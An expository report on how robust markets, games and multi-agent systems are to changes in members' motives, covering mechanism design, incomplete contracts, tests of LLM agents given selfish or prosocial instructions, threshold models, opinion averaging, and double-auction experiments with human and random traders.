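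He proves that a planner can achieve this if there are at least three members and *k* is less than *n*/2 − 1, which again allows two deviants among seven. The planner's goal must also meet two conditions. First, it must accept any outcome that all members, or all but one, rank first. Second, if a change in preferences makes an outcome unacceptable, at least *k* + 1 members must previously have liked that outcome at least as much as some alternative that one of them now prefers. The second condition excludes some natural goals, such as accepting any option that is somebody's favourite.

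The proof gives rules that would work. With seven members and *k* = 2, each member announces everyone's preferences, an outcome and a whole number.

- If at least five members announce the same preferences and the same suitable outcome, the group adopts that outcome.
- If exactly four do, the other three can replace the outcome by all naming the same alternative, but only if none of them would prefer that alternative according to the preferences the four announced.
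- Otherwise, whoever announced the highest number chooses.

At least one of the three dissenters must be non-faulty. If the four told the truth, the three have no reason to object, because they can only get an outcome they like no better. But if the four lied, the condition on preferences ensures that somebody has a reason to object. It is hard to imagine a committee working this way, and its members would need to know one another's preferences in detail. Eliaz concedes that bad Nash equilibria may remain if everyone believes that nobody is faulty.

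Selfish members may also leave an equilibrium together. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) calls an equilibrium *k-resilient* if no coalition of up to *k* members can make any of its members better off by deviating together. An equilibrium is *t-immune* if up to *t* members acting arbitrarily can't make the others worse off. It is (*k*,*t*)-*robust* if it has both properties at once, so that the coalition can't gain no matter what the arbitrary members do.

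Truthful bidding between Ann and Ben isn't even 1-immune, because Ben's bid of £99 hurts Ann. It isn't 2-resilient either, because Ann gets the painting free if the two agree that Ben will bid nothing. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is immune to any deviation, but it isn't 2-resilient, because both players gain by switching to cooperation together.

These definitions help to show when a group can manage without a *mediator*, a trusted go-between who collects everyone's private information and tells each member what to do. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, a set of slides on this work, states that members can't in general replace the mediator with conversation among themselves unless *n*, the number of members, is greater than 3*k* + 3*t*. A group of seven can therefore cope with one self-interested deviator and one arbitrary one. If the designer knows what the members want and the group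 can punish anyone it catches deviating, *n* only has to exceed 2*k* + 3*t*.

Even rules that tolerate deviant members usually have to assume some motive. Abraham and colleagues study secret sharing, in which each member holds a piece of a secret and members must combine their pieces to recover it. Their equilibria exist if members would rather learn the secret than not. A member who doesn't care about the secret has no reason to hand over her piece.

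### What a contract leaves out

A rule can only reward or punish what it can refer to. An *incomplete contract* is an agreement or rule that cannot distinguish all the circumstances that matter. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) argues that this incompleteness causes a loss of welfare that no realistic rule can remove while the members are selfish.

In the paper's example, two firms have AI agents that build software together. Each agent can work hard, slack, or defect by contributing nothing and still using the software. The contract can forbid defection but can't include terms about effort, because nobody can observe effort. The table shows what the agents receive when neither defects, using one set of numbers that fits the payoff formula in the paper's experiments.

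| | B works hard | B slacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A works hard** | 12, 12 | 9, 14 |
| **A slacks** | 14, 9 | 8, 8 |

Without a contract, a selfish agent always does best by defecting, so two selfish agents each get 0. With the contract, the best total is 24, but either agent can raise its own payoff from 12 to 14 by slacking. If one slacks, the other still does better by working hard, so selfish agents reach a total of 23 if they can settle who slacks. If they can't, and each chooses at random with odds that are best given the other's odds, the expected total is 20.

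In the general model, payoffs depend on which of several possible states of the world occurs. The contract's language sorts these states into groups, and a rule must apply identically to every state in a group. The rule may otherwise use any payment, fine, ban or recommendation. A group is *incontractible* if no single combination of actions is best in all its states.

Theorem 6 needs a stronger assumption, which the paper calls strict incontractibility. Under every available rule, there must be some chance of a state where no best outcome is a Nash equilibrium for selfish members. Given this assumption, every rule leaves a *cooperation gap*, the expected difference between the best possible total and the total in the best selfish equilibrium. The gap exists because every equilibrium falls short of the best total in the states where no best outcome is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium can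 exceed it in other states to make up the difference.

By Corollary 7, the gap can't shrink towards zero as the rules improve. Its minimum size is the probability of the least likely state multiplied by the smallest loss from any choice that isn't the best. If these are 1% and 2 points, the minimum gap is only 0.02 points.

The theorem comes close to restating its assumption, so its importance depends on how often the assumption holds. Huang and colleagues prove that the assumption holds in strict social dilemmas, where a member always gains by defecting, under either of two conditions. The first is that a member can defect from the best outcome without leaving evidence, so the rule has to treat her as if she had cooperated. The second is that penalties are too small to deter defection, as when defecting gains a member 5 points and the largest possible fine is 3. Both conditions are fairly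 common in ordinary life.

*Prosocial* agents give weight to the group's total as well as to their own payoff. In the table, an agent that switches from hard work to slacking gains 2 points and lowers the total by 1. It keeps working if it gives the group's total at least twice the weight of its own payoff, which is equivalent to valuing the other agent's points at least two thirds as much as its own. The contract doesn't need to mention effort for such an agent, because the agent already considers the other's loss when it decides.

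### Tests with language models

Huang and colleagues tested this on five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, in 27,000 plays of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt (a game in which cooperating is the best choice if the other player also cooperates). In some plays, effort was hidden, as in the software example. They told some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's, and gave the rest no instruction about motives. Agents with a contract had up to five turns to negotiate it. In one version, nobody enforced the contract. In another, a separate model turned it into a program that could impose fines or change the players' actions. The table gives average results for the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort.

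| Plays that reached the best possible total | Selfish instruction | No instruction | Prosocial instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0% | 9% | 99.5% |
| Unenforced contract | 10% | 89% | 100% |
| Enforced contract | 39% | 87% | 99.9% |

Under an enforced contract, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents was about 60 percentage points when effort was hidden. When effort wasn't hidden, the gap was 16 points, which could easily be due to chance. This fits the theory, since the contract could then cover everything that mattered.

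The percentages overstate the loss because they count a play as a failure even if it falls just short of the best total. In the prisoner's dilemma, selfish agents under an enforced contract earned 63% of the payoff that prosocial agents earned without one, and in the stag hunt they earned 87%. The prosocial results are also unsurprising, because an agent that has the payoff table and an instruction to maximise the group's total only needs to find the largest sum.

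Among agents given no instruction, four of the five models played almost exactly as selfish agents would when there was no contract and no hidden effort. But when effort was hidden, an unenforced agreement raised the share of best outcomes from 9% to 89%. This may be partly because the agents are told to honour their commitment in the paper's example prompt. Even so, a measure of how much an agent values others' points would not capture its willingness to keep a promise.

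The researchers also had five agents fish from a lake for up to twelve months. The lake held at most 100 tons of fish, and in the simpler version the remaining fish doubled each month, so the group could catch 50 tons a month indefinitely. Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons on average and made the fish last four months longer. Unenforced contracts raised the total catch by about 30 tons.

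Enforced contracts kept the lake's fish population alive longer but did not increase the catch, and in the simpler version they reduced it by about 28 tons. The agents often set catch limits far too low and rarely raised them later. They wrote poor rules even though a limit of 10 tons each would have been easy to write, so incomplete contracts can't explain the result.

### Whether the contract could say more

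The contracts in the two-player games were also narrower than they needed to be. In the software example, only an agent that slacks can receive 14 points. A contract that took 3 points from any agent that received 14 would leave a slacker with 11, so a selfish agent would prefer to work hard and receive 12. The experiments did not allow such a contract because the enforcement program received only the agents' declared actions, not their effort or payoffs. Yet in one of the paper's scenarios, two AI companies can see each other's abuse reports, though not the work behind their safeguards, so a real contract could refer to those reports.

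Paying for results can motivate effort even when the results depend partly on luck. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a miner who finds $2,000 of gold with probability two thirds if he works hard and one third if he doesn't, and otherwise finds $500. On a fixed wage he slacks, and his employer's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for the larger find persuades him to work hard and raises her expected profit to about $1,433, although she never sees how hard he works.

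Bonuses work less well when several people produce one result. If two partners split the proceeds equally, each receives only half of what her extra effort produces, so she may still slack. To give both of them the full benefit, somebody outside the partnership would have to pay the difference.

Another way to fill gaps in a contract is to ask the members, as in Eliaz's design. The economists Maskin and Tirole argued in 1999 that members who can forecast their possible payoffs may not need to describe every circumstance in advance, provided they can commit not to renegotiate. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this objection but reply that other economists dispute the commitment assumption. That assumption may be more realistic for software than for firms, since whoever deploys an agent could stop it from reopening an agreement. *CoopEval* (2026) notes that some contracts for sharing gains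 can exclude every inefficient equilibrium, though they may divide the gains unequally.

So incomplete contracts alone don't prove that selfish members must fall short. In its abstract in the ICML 2026 conference listing, *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* claims only that "no common mechanism" can remove the loss. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) goes further and cites the theorem as proof that no mechanism can close the gap under incomplete contracts, but it omits the assumption that the theorem mainly depends on.

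### Whether everyone has to be prosocial

Prosocial agents also need information. Huang and colleagues prove that enough concern for the group makes the best outcome an equilibrium if the agents know what that outcome is. The theorem compares a rule that can't distinguish the relevant states with agents that can. If the agents couldn't distinguish them either, they wouldn't know which action was best, however much they cared about the group.

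The paper's definition of a social dilemma also excludes the kind of trap that kept the altruistic households at the expensive well. Under this definition, a member who switches from defecting to cooperating raises the total whatever the others do, so prosocial agents never get stuck defecting together. Huang and colleagues mention earlier findings that altruism can do harm in congestion games, but set them aside because those games have no fixed cooperative action.

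When members' motivations may change, a group's most serious weakness is that one selfish agent can exploit the rest. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single defector can cause collapse, and suggest that agents might inspect one another's code before working together. The software example shows how much a contract helps with this problem. When only one agent defects, it receives 18 points and its hard-working partner loses 6. The table gives the total for each combination of motives.

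| Agents | No contract | Contract against defection |
|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 0 | 20 to 23 |
| One selfish, one fully prosocial | 12 | 23 |
| Both fully prosocial | 24 | 24 |

Two prosocial agents reach the best total without any contract, but the total falls by half if one turns selfish. With the contract, the same change lowers the total by 1 point. Even two malicious agents couldn't bring the total below 16, because no actions the contract allows produce less. In this example, the incomplete contract provides nearly all the protection against a change in motives, and prosociality adds the last few points.

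## Theory of populations that adapt, and when one changed member changes the result

Suppose one in five of a town's shops adds £10 to its prices because the owner has become greedier. If the other shops do nothing, the average price rises by £2. But those shops now face weaker competition, so they can raise their prices too. If each adds 75p for every £1 that the average rises, the first £2 leads them to add £1.50, which raises the average by another £1.20, and so on. The increases shrink each time, and the average ends up £5 higher than it started.

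Now suppose one in five boats in a fishing fleet lands 10 extra tonnes a week. The price of fish falls, so it pays the other boats to fish less. If each of them cuts its catch by 0.75 tonnes for every tonne that the fleet's average catch rises, the average ends up 1.25 tonnes higher instead of 2.

The shops' prices are *strategic complements*, meaning that when one agent does more, the others want to do more too. The boats' catches are *strategic substitutes*, meaning that the others want to do less. Suppose a share *s* of members change their action by *D*, and the rest each change theirs by *b* for every unit the average moves. The average then moves by *sD*/(1 − (1 − *s*)*b*). The value of *b* is 0.75 for the shops and −0.75 for the boats.

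Haltiwanger and Waldman (1985), in *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality*, studied this difference in populations where some agents forecast well and others badly. Fehr and Tyran (2005), in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*, explain that under complements the rational agents partly mimic the irrational ones and so magnify their effect. In one of their examples, four sellers have to adjust to a change that lowers everyone's best price. If all four expect last period's average price to continue, they take 12 periods to reach the new equilibrium under either substitutes or complements. Replacing one of them with a seller who correctly predicts what the others will do cuts this to 2 periods under substitutes but only to 11 under complements.

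These models are about skill, but the same arithmetic applies to motivation, because the other shops respond to a higher price in the same way whether greed or a mistake caused it. *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?* (Camerer and Fehr, 2006) applies the principle to motives. It argues that a selfish minority can make a whole group uncooperative if its behaviour gives the unselfish majority a reason to copy it, and that an unselfish minority can have the opposite effect.

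Substitutes also dampen beneficial changes. If one in five boats lands 10 tonnes less to protect the stock, the others catch more, and the average catch falls by only 1.25 tonnes. Something similar happened on the roads described earlier, where selfish commuters filled the space that altruistic lorry drivers had left.

Damping can also fail if members respond too strongly to old information. Suppose each boat cuts its catch by 1.5 tonnes for every tonne that last week's average was above normal. The fleet's average is then 2 tonnes above normal in the first week, 0.4 below in the second and about 2.5 above in the third, and the swings keep growing. Hu (2009), in *Information Lags Induce Cycles in Congestion Games*, finds cycles among agents who try to pick the less crowded of two options without up-to-date information.

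### Granovetter's crowd

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) considers choices between two options, such as whether or not to join a riot. He gives each person in a crowd a *threshold*, the number of others who must join before she does. Her threshold depends on what she would gain from rioting and how much she fears arrest, so a change in her motivation can change it.

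In Granovetter's example, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would follow the first rioter, though the average threshold would have risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. He notes that newspapers would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

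Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the general condition for everyone to join. At every level from 0 to 99 rioters, the number of people with thresholds at or below that level must exceed the level itself. In Granovetter's crowd it does so by exactly one, so one fewer such person at any level would stop the riot there. For example, if the person with a threshold of 50 had a threshold of 51 instead, the riot would stop at 50 people.

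A crowd with two people at each threshold from 0 to 49 is more robust. If any one person refuses to riot, the other 99 still do. The crowd is most vulnerable at the start, because nobody riots if both people with threshold 0 refuse.

Granovetter also considers crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve centered on 25. As the spread of thresholds increases, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes about 12.2. At that spread, there are about three people for each threshold near the middle of the curve, so once the few people with low thresholds have joined, each new rioter brings in several more.

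A crowd with much more varied thresholds would be less sensitive to a change in one member. With a standard deviation of 80, there would be at most one person for every two thresholds, so every two new rioters would bring in at most one more on average. *On Payoff Heterogeneity in Games with Strategic Complementarities* similarly finds that when players choose between two options, more variety among the players puts a tighter limit on the feedback between them.

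In Granovetter's first example, the full riot is much more fragile than the failed one. When he simulated friendships by giving friends' behaviour more weight than strangers', the crowd that had rioted in full most often produced a single rioter. The crowd that had originally produced one rioter rarely produced more than five or ten. He also calculated that if crowds of 100 form at random from a city with evenly spread thresholds, about half will end with one rioter or none.

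Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness in each person's behaviour can remove this sensitivity. They simulated crowds of 100 whose thresholds were drawn from a bell curve with the critical spread. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the crowds rioted almost in full and the rest failed to riot. When people acted against their thresholds about 3% of the time on average, all the crowds eventually rioted in full, because chance actions filled the gaps between thresholds. Crowds of ten remained hard to predict. The result in the larger crowds no longer depended on any one member, but it was always a riot, which is an improvement only if the cause is good.

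### One stubborn member among people who average their opinions

People also move their opinions towards those of others. In a simple model, each member repeatedly replaces her estimate of some quantity with the average of her own and her neighbours' estimates. Suppose Ben talks to both Ann and Cat, who never talk to each other. Ann and Ben start at 0 and Cat starts at 100. If all three keep averaging, they settle at about 29, but if Cat never changes her estimate, Ann and Ben both end up at 100.

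If one member of a connected group never changes her estimate and everyone else averages, the whole group ends up agreeing with her. Suppose the group could settle anywhere else, and consider the member whose estimate is then furthest from the stubborn member's. His estimate is an average that includes his neighbours', and nobody is further away than he is, so all his neighbours must be exactly as far away. The same is true of their neighbours, and so on through the network to the stubborn member, which is impossible because her distance from her own estimate is zero.

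Averaging is an extreme case of complements. If the shops fully matched every rise in the average price, *b* would be 1, and the formula would give a final rise of £10 no matter how few shops started it. But the change can take a long time to spread. In a group of 1,000 people who all hear one another, one stubborn member needs about 700 rounds to move the rest halfway to her view. Two stubborn members with opposite views prevent agreement and leave the others spread between them.

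LeBlanc and co-authors proposed a fix in 2013. Each agent ignores the *F* highest of her neighbours' estimates that are above her own and the *F* lowest of those below it. If there are fewer than *F* on one side, she ignores all of that side. She then averages the remaining estimates with her own. With *F* = 1, Ben would ignore Cat, and he and Ann would stay at 0. Like the median, this rule also discounts honest outliers.

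The method guarantees that the ordinary members will agree on a value within the range of their starting estimates if no ordinary member has more than *F* deviant neighbours and the network is well enough connected. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) restates the measure of connection that LeBlanc and co-authors used. A network is *r-robust* if, for any two separate groups of its members, at least one group contains a member with at least *r* neighbours outside that group. A (2*F* + 1)-robust network is well enough connected, because each member may ignore up to 2*F* neighbours.

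For example, suppose two committees have ten members each. Everyone talks to everyone on her own committee and to one person on the other. One committee's estimates all start at 0 and the other's at 100. With *F* = 1, each member ignores her only outside contact because that person's estimate is the most extreme she hears, so the committees never agree, even though nobody is stubborn or dishonest. If each member had three contacts on the other committee, the network would meet the condition.

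Lee, Yun and colleagues adapt the method to LLM agents that answer questions. Each agent rates its neighbours' answers and ignores up to *F* of the worst. This requires only an (*F* + 1)-robust network, because the agent discards answers from one end of the scale rather than both.

### Imitation, mistakes and retaliation

Members may also copy whoever is doing best. A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, whenever a small share of the population switches to any other strategy, those who switched earn less than those who didn't. Imitation then reverses the change. Defection is evolutionarily stable in the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report. If 5% of a population of defectors begin to cooperate, they average 0.15 points while the defectors average 1.15, so they go back to defecting and the population returns to mutual defection, which has the lowest total in the table. Cooperation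 is not evolutionarily stable, because a lone defector among cooperators earns 4 points while the cooperators earn 3.

Cooperation can survive when the same two players meet repeatedly. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, so a permanent defector can exploit it only once. But if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns retaliating until there is another mistake. However rare the mistakes are, two such players average only 2 points a round in the long run, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. *Robustness in a Variable Environment* (Gluck, McNamara and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of informal truces in the trenches of the First World War, where one impulsive shot could start a series of attacks.

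*Generous tit-for-tat* sometimes cooperates after the other player defects. *Win-stay, lose-shift* repeats its last move if that earned 3 or 4 points and switches if it earned 0 or 1. Both recover from mistakes, but a permanent defector earns more against either of them than against tit-for-tat.

| Strategy | After one mistake, if both players use it | Average points per round against a permanent defector | Average points per round for the defector |
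|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | They retaliate in turn until another mistake | 1 | 1 |
| Generous (forgives one defection in three) | Two retaliations on average, then cooperation | 0.67 | 2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | One round of mutual defection, then cooperation | 0.5 | 2.5 |

In all three cases the defector earns less than the 3 points available from cooperating, so a selfish player who expects many more rounds has no reason to defect. A spiteful player might defect against win-stay, lose-shift, because she loses half a point a round while her partner loses two and a half.

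A population can also lose its protection without anyone noticing. If everyone plays tit-for-tat and nobody makes mistakes, a player who always cooperates earns exactly as much as the rest. Such players can become common by chance, and the first defector to arrive will then do very well.

### Which conventions last

Some populations have more than one stable state. Suppose 20 villagers choose each week whether to hunt alone or with a random partner. Hunting alone brings in 3 meals. Hunting together brings each partner 4 meals if both turn up, but someone whose partner doesn't turn up gets nothing. Hunting together therefore brings in more meals on average only if more than three quarters of the village does it. Each villager does what would have brought her the most meals last week, except that one time in ten she does the opposite.

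If the whole village hunts together, six people have to deviate in the same week to end joint hunting, which happens about once in 90 weeks. Restoring it once everyone hunts alone takes sixteen people deviating in the same week, which happens about once in three trillion weeks. The villagers therefore spend nearly all their time hunting alone, which feeds them less than hunting together.

Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, developed this way of comparing conventions in 1993 papers. A state is *stochastically stable* if the population still spends a substantial share of its time there as deviations become ever rarer. In the village, only hunting alone qualifies. But if villagers deviated one time in a hundred, joint hunting would last about 30 million weeks on average, so the village's starting point would matter far more than which state is stochastically stable. These figures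 also assume that villagers deviate independently, whereas a family of six that leaves together could end joint hunting in one week.

Shared behaviour can destabilise a market too. In *The Dynamics of General Equilibrium*, Gintis (2007) simulated 3,000 traders who produced three goods between them. Each trader judged offers using private prices, and unsuccessful traders sometimes copied the prices of more successful ones. The market converged to equilibrium from random starting prices. Gintis then made some traders use a common price, which rose or fell with the gap between their total demand and supply. Prices were unstable at first when 10% of traders used the common price. When 40% did, prices repeatedly shot up to many times their equilibrium level because those traders all reacted the same way at once.

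### Survival as a substitute for motive

The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that competition can make an industry look as if its firms were maximising profit even if none of them tries to. Only firms that happen to make a profit survive. He compared them to travellers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, when only one road has petrol stations. Anyone who knows which road that is can predict where the travellers who are still moving will be.

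Gary Becker made a related argument in 1962 about budgets. Suppose households each have £60 and divide it at random between bread and other goods. On average they spend £30 on bread, which buys 30 loaves at £1 each but only 15 at £2. They buy less bread when its price rises, as the textbook predicts, because they can't spend money they don't have. (Experimenters later tested a similar idea with computer traders that bid at random.)

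Becker's argument explains why demand falls, but it doesn't show that households get what they want. On average, someone who hates bread still spends half her money on it. *Rethinking Microeconomics* (2013) similarly argues that some market patterns hold for many kinds of individual behaviour, whereas the usual efficiency theorems depend on rational choice.

Markets may cope with irrational members better than some games that economists have designed to produce the same outcomes as a competitive market. *Irrationality proofness* (2013) compares the two. If everyone is rational, the designed games can match the market's outcomes exactly, but one of the best-known games typically has no equilibrium if a single agent is irrational.

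Alchian's argument also depends on competition removing the firms that perform badly. DeCanio (1979), in *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience*, points out that whether competition drives out producers with irrational expectations depends on how costly and difficult it is to form rational ones. Fehr and Tyran ask why a consumer with inconsistent tastes would have to leave the market. They add that irrational investors may outlast rational ones, because irrational investors sometimes take bigger risks and earn higher average returns. A firm with little competition can survive for years while its owner lets generosity or grudges guide her decisions.

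The more serious objection applies even where competition works perfectly, because competition selects for profit, and higher profit may not mean higher welfare. Suppose one factory makes a product cleanly for £50 a unit. Another makes it for £40 by dumping waste in a river, which does £30 of damage downstream for each unit. Competition pushes the price down to £40, and the clean factory closes unless its owner can afford to lose £10 on every unit. Each unit now costs society £70 instead of £50. Replacing the owner of the dumping factory with a kinder one wouldn't help for long, since she would have to dump waste too or be driven out by someone who did.

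The same pressure can benefit the public if the rules change what is profitable. A charge of £30 a unit for dumping would raise the second factory's cost to £70, so the clean factory would survive whatever either owner wanted. But the result would then depend on the motives of the official who sets the charge, and competition wouldn't remove her if she set it too low.

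## Laboratory markets with people and with random traders

In an ordinary market, nobody knows the most each buyer would have paid or what each seller's costs are, so it is hard to tell how close the traders came to the best possible result. Experimenters avoid this by assigning the values and costs themselves. In the example below, each buyer wants one unit of a product and each seller has one to sell.

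| Buyer | Value to the buyer | Seller | Cost to the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | £10 | Dan | £2 |
| Ben | £8 | Eve | £5 |
| Cat | £3 | Fred | £9 |

When two people trade, their joint gain is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and the price only divides that gain between them. *Allocative efficiency* is the total gain the traders achieve, as a percentage of the largest total they could have achieved.

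| Who trades | Total gain | Allocative efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben buy from Dan and Eve | £11 | 100% |
| Only Ann and Dan trade | £8 | 73% |
| Ann and Cat buy from Dan and Eve | £6 | 55% |
| Everyone trades | £5 | 45% |

At any price between £5 and £8, exactly two buyers and two sellers want to trade, and they are the ones whose trades produce the largest total gain. But the traders don't know this price range, because each knows only one number in the first table. They could even reach the outcome in the last row without anyone making a loss, if Ann buys from Fred, Ben from Eve and Cat from Dan.

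### The double auction

In a *double auction*, buyers can announce bids and sellers can announce asking prices at any time, and everyone hears every offer. Suppose Ben bids £4 and Eve asks £9. Ben then raises his bid to £6, and Eve accepts. Their contract is binding, and in the simplest version both of them drop out while the others keep trading. When nobody will accept any more offers, the trading period ends and a new one begins with the same values and costs.

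Vernon Smith's *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962) reported ten classroom markets of this general kind. The first had eleven buyers and eleven sellers, and theory predicted six trades at $2.00. The average price was $1.80 in the first period and $1.86 in the second, then stayed within three cents of $2.00 for the remaining three. Five buyers had values too low to trade at the predicted price, and five sellers had costs too high. Only one buyer and one seller from these groups ever traded, both in the fourth period. The rules would have allowed all eleven pairs to trade for no gain, with the buyer who valued the good at $3.25 buying from the seller whose cost was $3.25, and so on.

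In an earlier experiment by Edward Chamberlin, people walked around and haggled in pairs. Gjerstad and Shachat's *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* reports that prices were volatile and that the traders achieved only a fraction of the possible gain. Public bidding in Vernon Smith's experiment probably explains part of the difference between the two results, but Smith's students also had several periods to learn, while Chamberlin's had one.

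Two of the later tests gave less clear-cut results. In one, only the sellers could announce prices. Five buyers paid between $2.69 and $2.80 early in the first period, then saw the price fall to $2.00. After that they refused high offers, and prices mostly stayed below the predicted $2.25.

In the other, every seller had a cost of $3.10, and there were more sellers than buyers willing to pay that much. The price should have been $3.10, but it settled about 20 cents higher because the sellers held out together. The profits in this test were imaginary. When Vernon Smith repeated the design with real money, including about five cents for making any trade at all, every trade in the third period was at exactly $3.10. A small change in what the sellers had to gain moved the price under the same rules.

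### Traders that bid at random

Becker's households, in the previous section, chose their purchases at random. Dan Gode and Shyam Sunder let random traders set the prices as well. *The Importance of Structural Rationality* (Sunder 2022) describes how this work grew out of a 1989 course on program trading that Sunder taught at Carnegie Mellon University. Twelve students traded by computer in a double auction, and prices soon settled in the low eighties, close to the predicted range of $82 to $86. The students then wrote programs to trade for them. Prices reached the same range but were more volatile.

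The students also wanted to compete against a program by their teacher, so Gode and Sunder wrote one with a single line of code. As a seller, the program offers to sell at a random price between its cost and $200. As a buyer, it bids a random amount between zero and its value. It has no memory, doesn't learn and doesn't try to get a good price, but it can never trade at a loss. Twelve copies achieved an allocative efficiency of about 99%, virtually the same as the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for errors in their software and found many, but none changed the result.

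They also tested random traders without the no-loss limit, which could bid more than a unit was worth to them or sell it for less than it cost. Prices varied much more in these markets, and Gjerstad and Shachat note that the outcomes were not efficient. The table with Ann and Fred shows why. If nothing stops Cat from bidding £9 or Fred from asking £1, everyone eventually trades, and efficiency falls to 45%.

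The limited traders do so well because the more they value something, the higher their random bids can go. Suppose one concert ticket is available, and one fan values it at £100 while a large crowd of people each value it at £50. If the organisers give the ticket away at random, somebody in the crowd will almost certainly get it. If everyone instead bids a random amount up to their own value and the highest bidder wins, the crowd's best bid will be just under £50. The fan will beat that half the time, so the winner will value the ticket at £75 on average.

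This is the worst case. If the crowd values the ticket at only £10, giving it to the wrong person wastes £90, but this happens one time in ten. If the crowd values it at £90, the wrong person wins nine times in ten, but the mistake costs only £10. In both cases, the ticket is worth an average of £91 to whoever gets it. The rule that the highest bid wins makes the larger mistakes rarer without any bidder weighing up these risks, provided that nobody bids more than the ticket is worth to them.

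Sunder gives 75% as the minimum average efficiency for an auction like this, and 81% for a type of double auction, where the wrong buyer can win only by outbidding the right one and also meeting the seller's asking price. These figures assume that traders can keep making offers. With only one round of bids and asks, the minimum drops to 50%, because a buyer and seller who could both gain often fail to agree. In *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient*, Gode and Sunder (1997) therefore credit the market's rules with most of the efficiency.

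### Whether the no-loss limit is a rule or a motive

Gode and Sunder originally treated the no-loss limit as part of the market too. They reasoned that a market makes traders settle their accounts, so nobody can spend more than they have. They concluded, in a passage that Gjerstad and Shachat quote, that "learning, intelligence, or profit motivation is not necessary" for high efficiency.

Gjerstad and Shachat reply that this confuses a buyer's budget with her value. A market can stop Cat from bidding £30 if she only has £20, but it can't stop her from bidding £9 for something worth £3 to her, because the organisers don't know what it is worth to her and have no reason to care. So the random traders do have a motive, which is to avoid trading at a loss. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* also concludes that these traders are more rational than people had believed.

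This objection seems right, and a double auction can withstand only some changes in motivation. Traders can be greedy, lazy or capricious without reducing the total gain much, as long as they eventually take a profitable trade and never take a losing one. But if Cat resents Ben so much that she bids £9 to keep the product from him, she gets his unit, and the total gain falls from £11 to £6. Kindness can also reduce the total. If Fred generously offers his unit for £4, he takes Eve's sale, and the total falls to £7 because he spent £9 to make something she could have made for £5.

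The experiments with people provide little evidence about such traders. Vernon Smith told buyers not to pay more than the number on their card and sellers not to accept less than the number on theirs. These instructions ruled out trading at a loss out of spite or generosity.

### Prices are less robust than efficiency

Gode and Sunder also claimed that the random traders' prices converged to the equilibrium. Cliff and Bruten challenged this in *Zero is Not Enough* (1997). They showed that the average price can be well away from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric, and that the size of the error can be predicted from probability theory.

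In Vernon Smith's test with identical sellers, every seller has a cost of $3.10 and there are too many sellers, so the equilibrium price is $3.10. Random sellers ask for anything from $3.10 upwards, so every trade happens at or above $3.10 and the average price must be above equilibrium. Human sellers can undercut one another until the price comes down, but random sellers don't adjust their asks when they lose sales.

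Even where the average price is right, individual prices vary a lot among random traders. Gjerstad and Shachat compared the spread of prices within a trading period. The median standard deviation was 8.53 for random traders, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for a simple program that learned from past offers which prices others were likely to accept.

This variation doesn't affect allocative efficiency, but it changes how much each trader gains. If Ann buys from Dan at £3, she gains £7 and he gains £1, while at £9 she gains £1 and he gains £7. The double auction therefore protects the total gain much better than it protects each trader's share.

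### When a sale harms somebody else

Allocative efficiency counts only the gains of people who trade. If each unit in the example did £10 of damage to a neighbour, every trade would make society worse off, but the market would still score 100%. Decent traders might refuse to take part.

According to the *replacement argument*, their refusal would achieve little, because somebody else would make the sale. Suppose ten sellers can each supply one unit of a harmful product for £5, and six buyers will each pay up to £10. Six sellers make a sale and four don't. If one of the six refuses to sell on moral grounds, one of the other four makes the sale instead, and the harm stays the same. The harm falls only once a fifth seller refuses. For the same reason, replacing a decent seller with a callous one doesn't increase the harm.

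Replacement is rarely this complete, because costs usually differ. Suppose a £1 rise in the price would bring in nine more units from other sellers and make one buyer drop out. If conscientious sellers withdraw ten units, the price rises by £1, other sellers replace nine of them, and total sales fall by one. The same damping happened in the fishing fleet.

The argument is much weaker for buyers in this market. If the buyers of ten units refuse, the price falls by £1, which attracts one new buyer and leads sellers to supply nine fewer units. Sales therefore fall by nine instead of one. Motives matter more on the side of the market that is harder to replace, which is the buyers' side where production can easily expand.

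Replacement can also weaken a seller's motive to refuse. If the damage will happen anyway, a seller who cares only about the neighbour has little reason to give up a profit, although one who objects to taking part has as much reason as before.

### Mice and money

Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, tested whether people behave worse in a market. Participants chose between money and a mouse's life. In the individual condition, a participant could save the mouse or take €10. In the two-person market, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to divide €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. The larger market had nine sellers, each with a mouse, and seven buyers.

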